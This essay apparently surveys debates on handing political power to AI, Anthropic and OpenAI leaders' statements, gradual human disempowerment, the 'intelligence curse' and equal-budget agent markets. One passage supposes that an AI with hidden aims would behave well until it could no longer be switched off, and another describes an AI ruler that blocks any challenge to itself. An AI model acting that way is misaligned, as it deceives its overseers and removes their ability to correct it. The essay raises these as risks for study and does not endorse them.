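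In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a slower danger. If anyone can copy a digital worker, competition pushes its wages down to the cost of running another copy. The most productive workers multiply, even if they have lost the capacity to enjoy anything. He called the extreme case, a very rich society in which nobody is conscious, "a Disneyland without children". A firm that limited copying on its own would lose business, but a singleton, his term for a single decision-maker at the global level, could limit it for everyone.

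Bostrom also recognised that a singleton could be bad, and that a whole civilisation would then go wrong. His later work on a "vulnerable world", in which new technologies let a few people do enormous harm, adds another reason for central control. These arguments support an authority that can stop particular dangerous contests, and it could do so with only a few powers. European states, for example, ended private wars between nobles without taking over the farms.

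### Government as a service

Most people's everyday dealings with the state, such as renewing a passport, reporting a burglary or waiting for a court date, have little to do with self-rule. If an AI judge could hear a small claim the same afternoon and give clear reasons, many people would prefer it to waiting fourteen months for a human judge. Amodei made modest suggestions of this kind in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote that AI might make legal decisions more impartial and help people get the public services the law already promises them. A supporter of handing decisions to AI can go further and treat the whole state as a service, which people should automate once a machine does it better, as they would bookkeeping.

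The comparison with a bookkeeper works better for carrying out decisions than for making them. An AI could find the cheapest way to raise £10 billion in tax, but whether landlords or pensioners should pay is a conflict of interests, and no audit can show that the answer was correct. A supporter could rightly reply that settling such conflicts fairly is also a skill, and that politicians often do it badly. But customers can leave a bookkeeper they distrust, while few people can easily leave their country. Voting gives them some of the power that customers have because they can switch. Replacing the legislature with an AI that nobody elected would weaken that power, whereas automating the passport office would not.

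Supporters of handover also argue from safety records. Mills reports their view that people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Such statistics are at least possible to collect. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, an equally dangerous fleet of self-driving cars would have only about a 5 per cent chance of covering 300 million miles without a death. Covering that distance without a death would therefore be good evidence that a fleet was safer.

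Governments make few of their most important decisions often enough to test an AI on them. A country may rewrite its constitution or enter a major war once in a generation, and nobody can rerun the decision to see whether an AI would have done better. An AI could build up a record in more routine work, such as small claims or flood warnings. But people could still switch it off during that time, so an AI with hidden aims would have good reason to behave well until they couldn't. Self-driving cars are easier to trust partly because the passenger chooses the destination and a regulator can order a recall.

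People might reasonably give an AI with a good record about as much authority as they give a central bank. Many elected governments let unelected officials set interest rates because they expect those officials to control inflation better than ministers facing election. Legislators set the bank's mandate and can change it. An AI with a long record of good economic forecasts could do a similar job without people handing over control, since they would keep the power to take the job away.

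### From a limited guardian to full rule

Alexander presents several versions of handover, the fifth of which he calls God. Parekh lists five visions: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Teslo considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of handover so far.

The names in Parekh's list suggest how the arrangements differ. Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded the secular Turkish republic, and the army, which saw itself as the republic's guardian, later removed several elected governments. An AI on that model would leave ordinary politics to people and intervene when they went beyond certain limits. Political philosophers use "night watchman" for a state that does little besides protect people against violence, theft and fraud. An AI watchman could prevent the races that worried Bostrom while leaving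 people to arrange everything else. A president holds an office defined by a constitution, usually alongside courts and a legislature. In a parliament of AIs, the other members could outvote a faulty one unless they shared its fault.

The version called God has no such limits. In a passage Teslo quotes, Alexander writes that if people build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". He suggests telling it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version, and asks how anyone could ever establish that an AI was benevolent enough. Alexander's statement is conditional, so a person could agree with it and still oppose every handover anyone is likely to propose, because they think nobody can meet the condition. It also matters who has to be satisfied, since a company's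 safety team and the world's voters might reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

An AI with narrow powers can take more control from people than one with broad powers, if nobody can dismiss it. For example, an AI might forbid only research that could produce a plague, then rule that a vaccine laboratory falls under the ban. If it can prevent any challenge to itself, it is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and the laboratory has nobody to appeal to. People would have more control under an AI that ran every ministry but faced a vote every four years, as long as it obeyed the result.

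### What Anthropic's leaders want

In November 2026 the argument became a dispute about Anthropic. Mills reported for the news site Axios that some of the company's staff supported handing decisions to AI. He called the view common inside the company and wrote of a consensus among some employees, but did not make clear how many. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had argued publicly for human control many times and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

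Mills also collected Amodei's remarks. In February 2026 he told *The New York Times* that when lives or safety were at stake, people would "really want to turn it over" to AI. The same month, he argued in a CBS interview that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In November 2024 he had predicted that AIs would be "the leaders" and would order humans around. According to Mills, he was talking about professors who supervise graduate students, and how AI might reverse the roles in research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) repeated the prediction without this context, which makes it sound like a forecast about government. Mills also notes his view that people will in many cases want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

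*Machines of Loving Grace* contains the passage closest to a handover of decisions to AI. Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems give resources to people according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement ultimately based on human values. He listed this as one of several possibilities, along with a basic income, and warned that all of them could have serious problems. Still, a system that decides who receives resources, and for what, performs one of the main functions of government. Amodei left open whether voters could overrule it.

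Amodei responded to the Axios report on the day it appeared. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and described his view of letting AI complete particular tasks as "mixed". Castro adds that he compared the question to old arguments about whether faster decisions could justify autocracy. He accepted that some uses of AI might have to slow down or stop while people adapted to the loss of jobs. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he accuses rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control without making different products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier in the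 month, so he and Amodei have given nearly the same public answer on who should govern.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. According to Parekh, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues instead that building machines to replace people is incompatible with a truly democratic approach, because nobody voted for it and nobody would.

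Critics also cite an old Anthropic slide that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces it to a 2023 presentation about Anthropic's safety policy, and he doubts that it had full corporate approval or expressed Amodei's view. He found Amodei's denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

On this evidence, Amodei opposes formal government by AI and expects people to delegate a great deal to it. He wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but, as The Straits Times observed, he did not say where the line should be. That makes his position harder to judge. The newspaper also noted that Anthropic said in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September.

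### Self-rule as a good in itself

In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Ball, the head of OpenAI's small team on AI and society, argued against what he calls the "silent consensus", the belief in the AI industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. OpenAI published a version the next month as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that "people share the intuition that it is inevitable", whether or not they think it is good.

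Ball's main evidence comes from the labour market. He said that if somebody had described today's AI to believers in the consensus five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is now. This is a fair criticism of their timing, but it doesn't show that the process will stop short of what they expected. Ball admitted that his view could prove wrong, and said that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, many of liberalism's founding principles may have to be abandoned.

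Teslo's objection would stand even if a handover were inevitable in practice, since most of humanity has not consented to it. Voters could consent in a referendum, but they could not withdraw their consent afterwards, and their grandchildren would never have given it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that is the reason for respecting their choices. By the same reasoning, a country could give an AI authority for a fixed term but not permanently.

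In 2004 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and that it should act where those improved wishes agree. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition". In response, Jack Despain Zhou's *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) argues that nobody could trust any single authority with everyone's wishes, however good its intentions. Zhou denies that even one person has a single will of the kind Yudkowsky describes. He sees each person and each society as a coalition of wills that struggle for control. On this view, a permanent settlement creates permanent losers, who are right to reject it because, unlike the losers of an election, they can't try again in a few years.

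Zhou also values self-rule apart from its results. He wants a future in which people can perfect themselves, and he distrusts one that solves all their problems for them. A friend of his who had never tried to finish the video game Pokémon Blue at record speed asked Claude to optimise a computer-assisted run, and had a world record within a couple of days. A country could get excellent laws in the same way, without its citizens learning how to argue or compromise.

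A gentle ruler might not satisfy Zhou, and the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom helps explain why. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that people are unfree whenever somebody has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never uses it, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Zhou hopes that if enough people write down what they want, a machine that received control would read their words and "hand the pen right back". On Pettit's view, people would then be free only if the machine could not take control again.

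Supporters of handover can answer that self-rule may lead to avoidable deaths. If government by AI would prevent a pandemic that kills 50 million people, insisting on human government seems hard to justify, especially since many of the victims would never have had much political influence. The Roman Republic partly solved this problem by appointing dictators in emergencies for no more than six months. This worked for about three centuries, but Sulla and Caesar later revived the office without the time limit. People who gave an AI emergency powers would therefore need a way to end its term without its cooperation.

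### The option of not building superintelligence

Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handover is either worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence. He also thinks critics of handover have a harder problem than they admit. He writes that most AI companies know people do not want a handover, but that these companies have no better plan. They speak vaguely about democracy and hope to work something out later with the help of wiser AIs.

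Mowshowitz gives the example of Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI who wants people to keep control. Barak would monitor AIs to keep them in check and would give aligned AIs a lead over misaligned ones, so that no misaligned AI becomes strong enough to endanger the world. By Mowshowitz's account, Barak accepts that people will quickly lose control on the present path. His plan works only if something limits how fast AI advances, and he has no good way to choose or enforce such a limit.

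The instability comes from competition. A company whose staff check every AI decision acts more slowly than a rival whose staff don't, and may lose its customers. An army slowed in the same way may lose a war. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon argued, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but that for decades the organisations that did best were those that gave more of themselves to the machines. Competitive pressure is a serious problem for any arrangement that relies on voluntary restraint, but less so for rules that bind all competitors at once. No airline loses business by putting two pilots in a large passenger jet, because regulators require every airline to do it.

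Rules of that kind require information, and governments have little of it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants governments to get regular reports on how far AI companies have automated AI development. Such reports could show that a company was handing its own research over to AI well before anyone proposed a handover of government.

A temporary ban would go further. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and strong public support. The second condition addresses Teslo's complaint about consent. A ban could delay medical progress. Amodei hoped in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. A ban on superintelligence need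 not cover weaker systems, which could go on helping to design drugs, but it would delay whatever superintelligence could achieve beyond that, and nobody can yet measure how much that would be.

Someone would also have to enforce the ban. Teslo has said some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. The "SURA" in Buterin's title stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". The idea is that employees who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign and warn the press and governments. Alexander opposes this idea. Resignations would not stop the other companies, but they might help persuade governments to act.

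To stop every developer, governments would need inspectors with access to every large data centre in the world. People who fear a singleton have reason to be uneasy about that much central power. States could keep it far weaker than Bostrom's singleton by creating it under a treaty they were free to leave, although that would make the treaty less reliable. If the ban turned out to be a mistake, people could repeal it and build superintelligence later, but they might be unable to reverse a handover.

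## The case that people lose power under either arrangement

People could lose most of their influence even if they refuse to hand power over to AI and no AI seizes control. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen as AI replaces people step by step, a process they call gradual disempowerment. If they are right, both a world of personal agents and a well-run system of central automation could leave people living comfortably but deciding very little.

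### Why institutions have served people so far

The argument dates from January 2025 and starts from the claim that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. People also have influence because these institutions can't run without them. A company needs staff and customers, a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence that comes from being needed is easy to underrate, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

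Schools are one example. A government that wants a productive economy has to educate its workers, and educated people tend to ask for a say in how they are governed. According to the paper, the need for educated workers helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within about two generations. A government whose economy ran on AI could keep it productive without schools.

History supports this claim only in part. After the fourteenth-century Black Death made workers scarce, labourers in England won higher wages, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later responded to scarce labour by tying peasants to the land. Plantation owners needed slaves and gave them no rights. Being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need. People whom nobody needs have nothing to withhold, so this qualification offers little comfort for the future.

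### How one loss of influence leads to another

An employer choosing between a person and an AI has several reasons to choose the AI. It works through the night, it is cheap to copy, and the employer doesn't have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it. The shift from people to AI can begin before the AI is ready. A student who expects AI to read medical scans in ten years may decide not to train as a radiologist, and hospitals that then can't find radiologists will buy the AI sooner.

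Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while they make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, the more extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities, even though the economy is very rich.

Culture has also needed people to pass it on, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write and recommend much of what people read and watch. If they also became a large part of the audience, an ideology hostile to people could spread without human followers. This is the most speculative part of the argument. In a milder version, human culture might flourish while people have little power. Many Indigenous peoples in North America are in a similar position, with better tools for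 their art and a wider audience for it than ever, but little influence on the states they live in.

In government, AI could replace taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Police with AI surveillance might stop protests before they began. Parliaments could still vote, but members might depend on AI to draft the laws and to explain what they meant.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution's influence on another, which people usually count on to correct problems, can do harm as easily as good. They cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers can likewise pay for lobbying that makes replacing them easier. Asking the government to share out the proceeds has a less obvious drawback, because citizens would come to depend on the government for their income just as it stopped depending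 on their taxes.

The argument assumes that AI, with robots for the physical work, becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people in almost every job. If people kept some large and valuable class of work, they would keep some of their leverage. The argument doesn't assume a scheming AI, a coup or a sudden leap in what AI can do. People could lose power even if every AI did exactly what its operator asked.

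This argument clearly applies to central automation. People would live on payments from a company or government that got little from them in return and could cut the payments without hurting itself. The argument also applies to individually steered AI, although that arrangement looks safer because everyone has an agent on their side. Suppose a shopkeeper's agent replaces her bookkeeper. The bookkeeper, now short of money, has his own agent draft his will instead of paying a solicitor. Both agents serve their users loyally, but each takes income away from someone else. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates that argue for people's interests among their possible remedies, but they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process as a whole.

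### When labour's share falls from 60 to 5

For more than a century, about 60 per cent of US economic output has gone to pay for labour, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. An invented example shows what people would lose if that share collapsed.

Imagine a country of 100 people that produces 100 units of goods a year. Everyone works for the same wage, and wages total 60 units. The other 40 go to the ten people who own all the capital (land, buildings and machines). The government taxes wages at 40 per cent and income from capital at 15 per cent. Then AI takes over most of the work, and total wages fall to 5 units. To keep the sums simple, total output stays at 100.

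| | Labour's share is 60 | Labour's share is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 24 | 2 |
| Tax from capital | 6 | 14.25 |
| Total tax | 30 | 16.25 |
| Owners' loss from a week-long general strike | 0.77 | About 0 |
| Yearly income of a person without capital, before tax | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Yearly income of an owner of capital, before tax | 4.6 | 9.55 |

To raise 30 units again, the government would have to increase its tax on capital from 15 to about 29.5 per cent. It could then afford everything it bought before, but wages would supply about 7 per cent of its revenue, down from 80 per cent. Ministers would have to worry that the ten owners might move their wealth abroad, but the government would lose very little revenue if the other ninety people stopped earning.

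Strikes lose their force in the same way. While labour's share is 60, a week-long strike that stops everything destroys about 1.9 units of output. The owners save about 1.15 units in wages, so they lose about 0.77 units overall and have good reason to negotiate. Once the share is 5, AI keeps working without the strikers. Output falls by about 0.1 units that week, and the owners save the same amount in wages, so the strike costs them nothing. Workers whom nothing else could replace, such as those who repair high-voltage power lines, could still stop the whole economy, but that would also let them demand much more than a share of 5.

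Suppose each of the ninety people without capital gets an agent as capable as a good programmer or lawyer. The first few people to get one could sell its work for a lot of money. But if anyone can run the same agent for $2,000 a year, nobody will pay much more than that for a year of its work, and most of the money will go to whoever owns the computers. The agent would still be useful for things like disputing an unfair bill or teaching its user Portuguese, but it would earn money only if the user added something others lack, such as a trusted name or a professional licence.

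Growth could make the loss much less painful. If output rose tenfold, a person without capital would earn 0.5 units, nearly as much as before, but would be disempowered relative to an owner, who would receive 95.5. Spreading ownership would make a much bigger difference. If each of the 100 people owned a hundredth of the capital, everyone would receive one unit a year before and after the change, even without growth. They would then have to rely on the government to protect their property, even though it would no longer need their work.

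### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten a ruler's hold on power, through votes or revolt. AI that could do all human work would bring in that money without needing people. They named the resulting danger after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

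The evidence from oil states is mixed. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil wealth.

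So oil money did not determine how either ruler treated his people. Eibl and Hertog argue that most Gulf monarchies, including Oman, were generous because credible threats of revolt gave rulers a reason to buy support with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work in an autocracy with advanced AI. A ruler can later withdraw concessions made under threat, and one with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones might not need to fear revolt.

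Norway is the most hopeful case. It had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for today's rich democracies. But only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from oil, and it still needs its citizens for most of the rest, so we can't tell from Norway how a democracy would fare if it hardly needed its citizens' work.

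Political scientists also dispute whether oil harms democracy in general. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no sign that relying on natural resources made them more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil profits that foreign companies had kept. If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm comes from governments receiving money without needing their citizens, which is the part of the comparison with oil that matters most for AI.

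Drago and Laine would see the curse taking hold if AI companies came to supply as large a share of government revenue as oil does in Norway or Saudi Arabia, or mining does in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue. AI companies' share of revenue could show a government becoming less dependent on workers, but not how the government would respond. Mining provides about a third of the Congolese state's revenue, close to Norway's figure for oil, yet nearly three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day.

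In some respects AI could be worse than oil. Oil states still need people to run the pumps and the army, and they have a reason to educate their citizens for when the oil runs out. AI could also do the soldiers' work, and nobody expects it to run out.

### Why Drago and Laine want AI in many hands

Drago and Laine think the most likely way to bring on the curse is for a strong central authority to own the AI and share the proceeds. One body would then control both the technology and most of the economy, and people would have no recourse if it became corrupt. They compare this to the Soviet Union, where Lenin's followers expected the revolutionary state to wither away, but Stalin inherited it.

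Drago and Laine propose a three-part plan. Governments and companies would build defences against AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks, so that a disaster does not create demand for central control. Developers would spread AI widely, and reformers would make governments more accountable to voters. In the short term, Drago and Laine favour tools that make workers more productive over agents that replace them. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

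The longer-term proposal is an economy in which each agent belongs to one person, earns that person's income and relies on their taste and local knowledge. The state would tax the person rather than the agent. This is a clever answer to the tax problem in the example, because a government that wanted revenue would again want its citizens to do well. But it works only if people contribute something to what their agents earn. If the agents could earn just as much without them, only the law would stop the government from taxing the agents directly.

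Drago and Laine find a hopeful precedent in ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Power spread when iron, which was plentiful, made it possible to arm whole armies of foot soldiers. But this happened because iron weapons still needed soldiers to wield them. A million people might own an army of AI-controlled drones, and none of them would be needed to fight. Wide ownership could keep power dispersed for some time, but it would not by itself make people necessary.

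The two writers partly concede this, saying that tools for human workers are not a permanent fix and may widen the gap between exceptionally talented people and everyone else. They hope the tools will give more people time to acquire savings and a stake in AI businesses while their work is still worth something. But they worry that price could get in the way, because an AI that costs around $20,000 a year would be cheap for a company replacing a skilled employee but too expensive for most employees to buy themselves.

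### How much human work AI is replacing now

AI agents have become far better at paid work in the past year. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

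An agent that succeeds on two projects in five does not yet replace the same share of freelancers, because clients still have to find out which results are good enough, and freelancers also help clients work out what they want. But the index covers complete jobs that somebody paid for, so it is a better guide than an exam to whether agents can replace paid work. The success rate rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year, which leaves workers little time to retrain.

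The employment figures are harder to interpret. A study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, Axios reported in November 2026. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and describe AI only as a possible cause.

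Their caution is sensible, because interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023 and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Drago and Laine predicted in April 2025 that companies would first stop recruiting junior staff and begin large layoffs only later, which fits the American pattern. But companies also cut hiring before they cut staff in an ordinary slowdown, so the pattern fits both explanations. The figures also show that the country as a whole gained about 3.7 million jobs, so employers still need people even if AI is reducing the demand for office workers.

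A fall in employment also would not prove that people had lost political influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring such a loss more directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and whether ordinary democratic methods still change policy.

### Whether loyal AI, property and votes would protect people

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic accepts much of this but doubts that everybody would lose power. AI systems would not own anything by default, so when wages disappeared, the income would go to the people who own capital. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. And if developers had solved alignment, the leaders of governments and AI companies would have truthful, extremely capable assistants to warn them that they were about to lose control. These leaders would also be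 few enough to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that a future in which all humans lose power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good objection to the claim that nobody would remain in charge, but it gives much less reason to think that most people would. On the critic's own reasoning, ten owners in the example receive 95 units a year, and the critic agrees that the process tends to leave a few people with most of the economic power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines such an outcome, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho considers this unlikely but very damaging, and thinks AI might instead create great abundance and freedom.

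Ordinary users might have truthful assistants too, as Zuckerberg hopes. But in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, an essay from February 2025, Kulveit argues that the more capable an AI is, the more likely it is that a powerful company or government made it and influenced whose interests it serves. On the present course, he says, a person's AI will not be a faithful representative running in their garage. For everyone to have a very capable AI on their side, individuals would first need to gain a great deal of the power that companies and states now hold. Supporters of personal agents therefore can't start by assuming this loyalty, because securing it is a large part of what they need to achieve.

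A warning also has to change what people do. The critic describes how warnings might fail even without hostile AI. People could come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers, and could take honest warnings as attacks on their status. Even a shopkeeper who believes her agent's warning about vanishing jobs still saves money by not hiring a bookkeeper. (How far people come to rely on such advice, and how hard competition pushes companies and states, are large questions in themselves.)

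Property would protect those who have enough of it, as long as the law held. But Kulveit and colleagues note that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with enormous wealth and still lost power to a new class of entrepreneurs. Votes protect more people, and the protection can be strong. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet few elected governments dare to cut their pensions. Readers of *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to production. One reply was that the people who do contribute care about them. Workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

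That answer works less well once hardly anybody contributes. The owners of the AI would have ties to their own elderly parents but not to most other citizens. Everyone else would rely on governments obeying election results, which they do partly because soldiers, officials and taxpayers might otherwise refuse to cooperate. Kulveit complains that defenders of each institution tend to expect another one to solve the problem. Economists expect the state to redistribute income, and when he asks what will keep the state honest, people point to democratic culture. He writes that each answer is reasonable alone, but all of these institutions would be losing their need for people at the same time.

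The pensioners are still evidence that a firmly established right can outlast the usefulness of the people who hold it, at least for decades and in a society where other people work. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be stronger if they showed how quickly such rights would weaken.

### Whether people would notice in time

A slow process gives people a chance to notice it and respond. The critic thinks this is a reason to leave much of the work until later, when the problem is easier to understand and better AI can help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, goes further, arguing that the forecast leaves out most of what societies do under pressure. He writes that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss leads to another but hardly any in which a loss provokes resistance. He expects organised conflict between people who live off AI and people it has displaced.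 He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union regulates markets and protects workers much more than the United States does.

Jedlička's main examples of resistance are the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He admits that such revolts often had little lasting effect and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. But he points out that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers were. His criticism weakens the idea that people's power would decline smoothly and uniformly. It doesn't show that the resistance would win, and a country torn by such a conflict could also end up under a government that people can't remove.

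Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people would reverse course in time. Companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence policy and public opinion, so people who wanted to reverse course would face richer opponents each year. People could also lose relative power while appearing to do well. In a model the paper adapts from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a time as AI spreads, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, but collapse before AI has taken over all of them. Voters who judged by their pay would see their situation improving until quite late. Kulveit and colleagues support limits on what AI may decide or own, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, since a country that gave up the economic benefits could fall behind others that didn't.

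The critic therefore underestimates the risk of waiting for clearer evidence. People have the most power to set terms while employers and governments still need them, which is also when the harm is hardest to see. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI, because the studios had no other good source of scripts. If the writers had waited until AI could write scripts as well as they did, the studios could have carried on without them.

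## Proposals for many AIs under common rules

The screenwriters' strike set terms for one industry, but several researchers want to set them for AI agents in general before too much depends on the agents. People would still steer their own agents, but all agents would obey some common rules, much as drivers choose where to go but all stop at red lights. Supporters of this middle course accept the case against a single holder of power, but also that billions of agents without shared rules could do great damage. The difficulty is that somebody has to write and enforce the rules.

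### Agent markets behind a wall

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind expect AI agents to trade with each other far faster than people can follow. They call the markets where this happens a sandbox economy, and they think the world is drifting towards a very permeable one, meaning that trouble inside it would spread easily to the ordinary economy and back. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacting to each other seem to have caused a sudden collapse in American share prices.

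To keep a crash of that kind from reaching people's savings, agents could trade in their own currency, and people could supervise its exchange for ordinary money. Some exchange would be necessary, since an agent that can't pay a real hotel is no use to a traveller. A company also has little reason to restrict its agents to the separate currency if its rivals don't, because customers may prefer agents that can spend dollars anywhere. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat the separation as a collective action problem. Solving it would probably take a rule that binds everyone who runs agents.

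Inside the market, agents could trade favours on their users' behalf. Suppose two people want the same holiday flat. The agent of the person who cares less gives up the flat and receives some of the agent currency, which it can spend later on something that person wants more. This resembles Krier's bargaining, except that the market's designers decide how much currency each person starts with, and they could give everyone the same amount.

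### An auction with equal budgets

The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In a 1981 essay on equality, he imagined shipwrecked people who divide an island's resources by auction, each starting with the same number of clamshells to spend. The division passes his "envy test" if nobody prefers someone else's purchases to their own. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents bid this way for shared resources such as computing power, data sets and priority in a queue.

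Suppose a town owns 120 hours of fast computing and 60 hours of a delivery robot's time each week. Ana edits films and wants mostly computing. Ben has a bad back and wants mostly the robot. Chloe wants both equally. Each person's agent has 100 credits to divide between the two resources, and the town shares out each resource in proportion to the bids. Ana's agent bids 80 on computing and 20 on the robot, Ben's does the opposite, and Chloe's bids 50 on each. Bids on each resource total 150 credits, so computing costs 1.25 credits an hour and the robot costs 2.5. The table compares the result with an auction in ordinary money, in which Ana can spend $400 and the others $100 each, and everyone splits their budget in the same proportions as before.

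| | Equal budgets | Ordinary money |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 64 hours of computing, 8 of robot time | 98 hours of computing, 23 of robot time |
| Ben | 16 hours of computing, 32 of robot time | 6 hours of computing, 23 of robot time |
| Chloe | 40 hours of computing, 20 of robot time | 15 hours of computing, 14 of robot time |

With equal budgets, nobody has reason to envy anyone else, because everyone has the same 100 credits and faces the same prices. Ben could have bought what Ana did. With ordinary money, Ana gets as much robot time as Ben although she cares about it far less, and both of the others would gladly swap with her.

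But equal budgets don't make the agents equal. Suppose Ben has a cheap agent that misreads what he wants and bids 50 credits on each resource. He gets 25 hours of robot time instead of 32, along with computing he has little use for. He still wouldn't prefer what Ana or Chloe bought, so the auction passes the envy test despite the harm to him. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid better, and cite early experiments in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A better agent may also get more work out of each hour.

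Ben also spends most of his credits on lifting and carrying that Ana can do for herself. Dworkin saw this problem and proposed compensating disabled people separately, based on the insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk of disability.

People without agents lose as well. If a fourth resident has Chloe's tastes and 100 credits but no agent to bid for him, each of the others gets a third more than if he had taken part. A cheat could also invent residents to collect several budgets, so the market would need proof that each budget belongs to a different living person. People already verified could vouch for others, or a device could scan everyone's irises.

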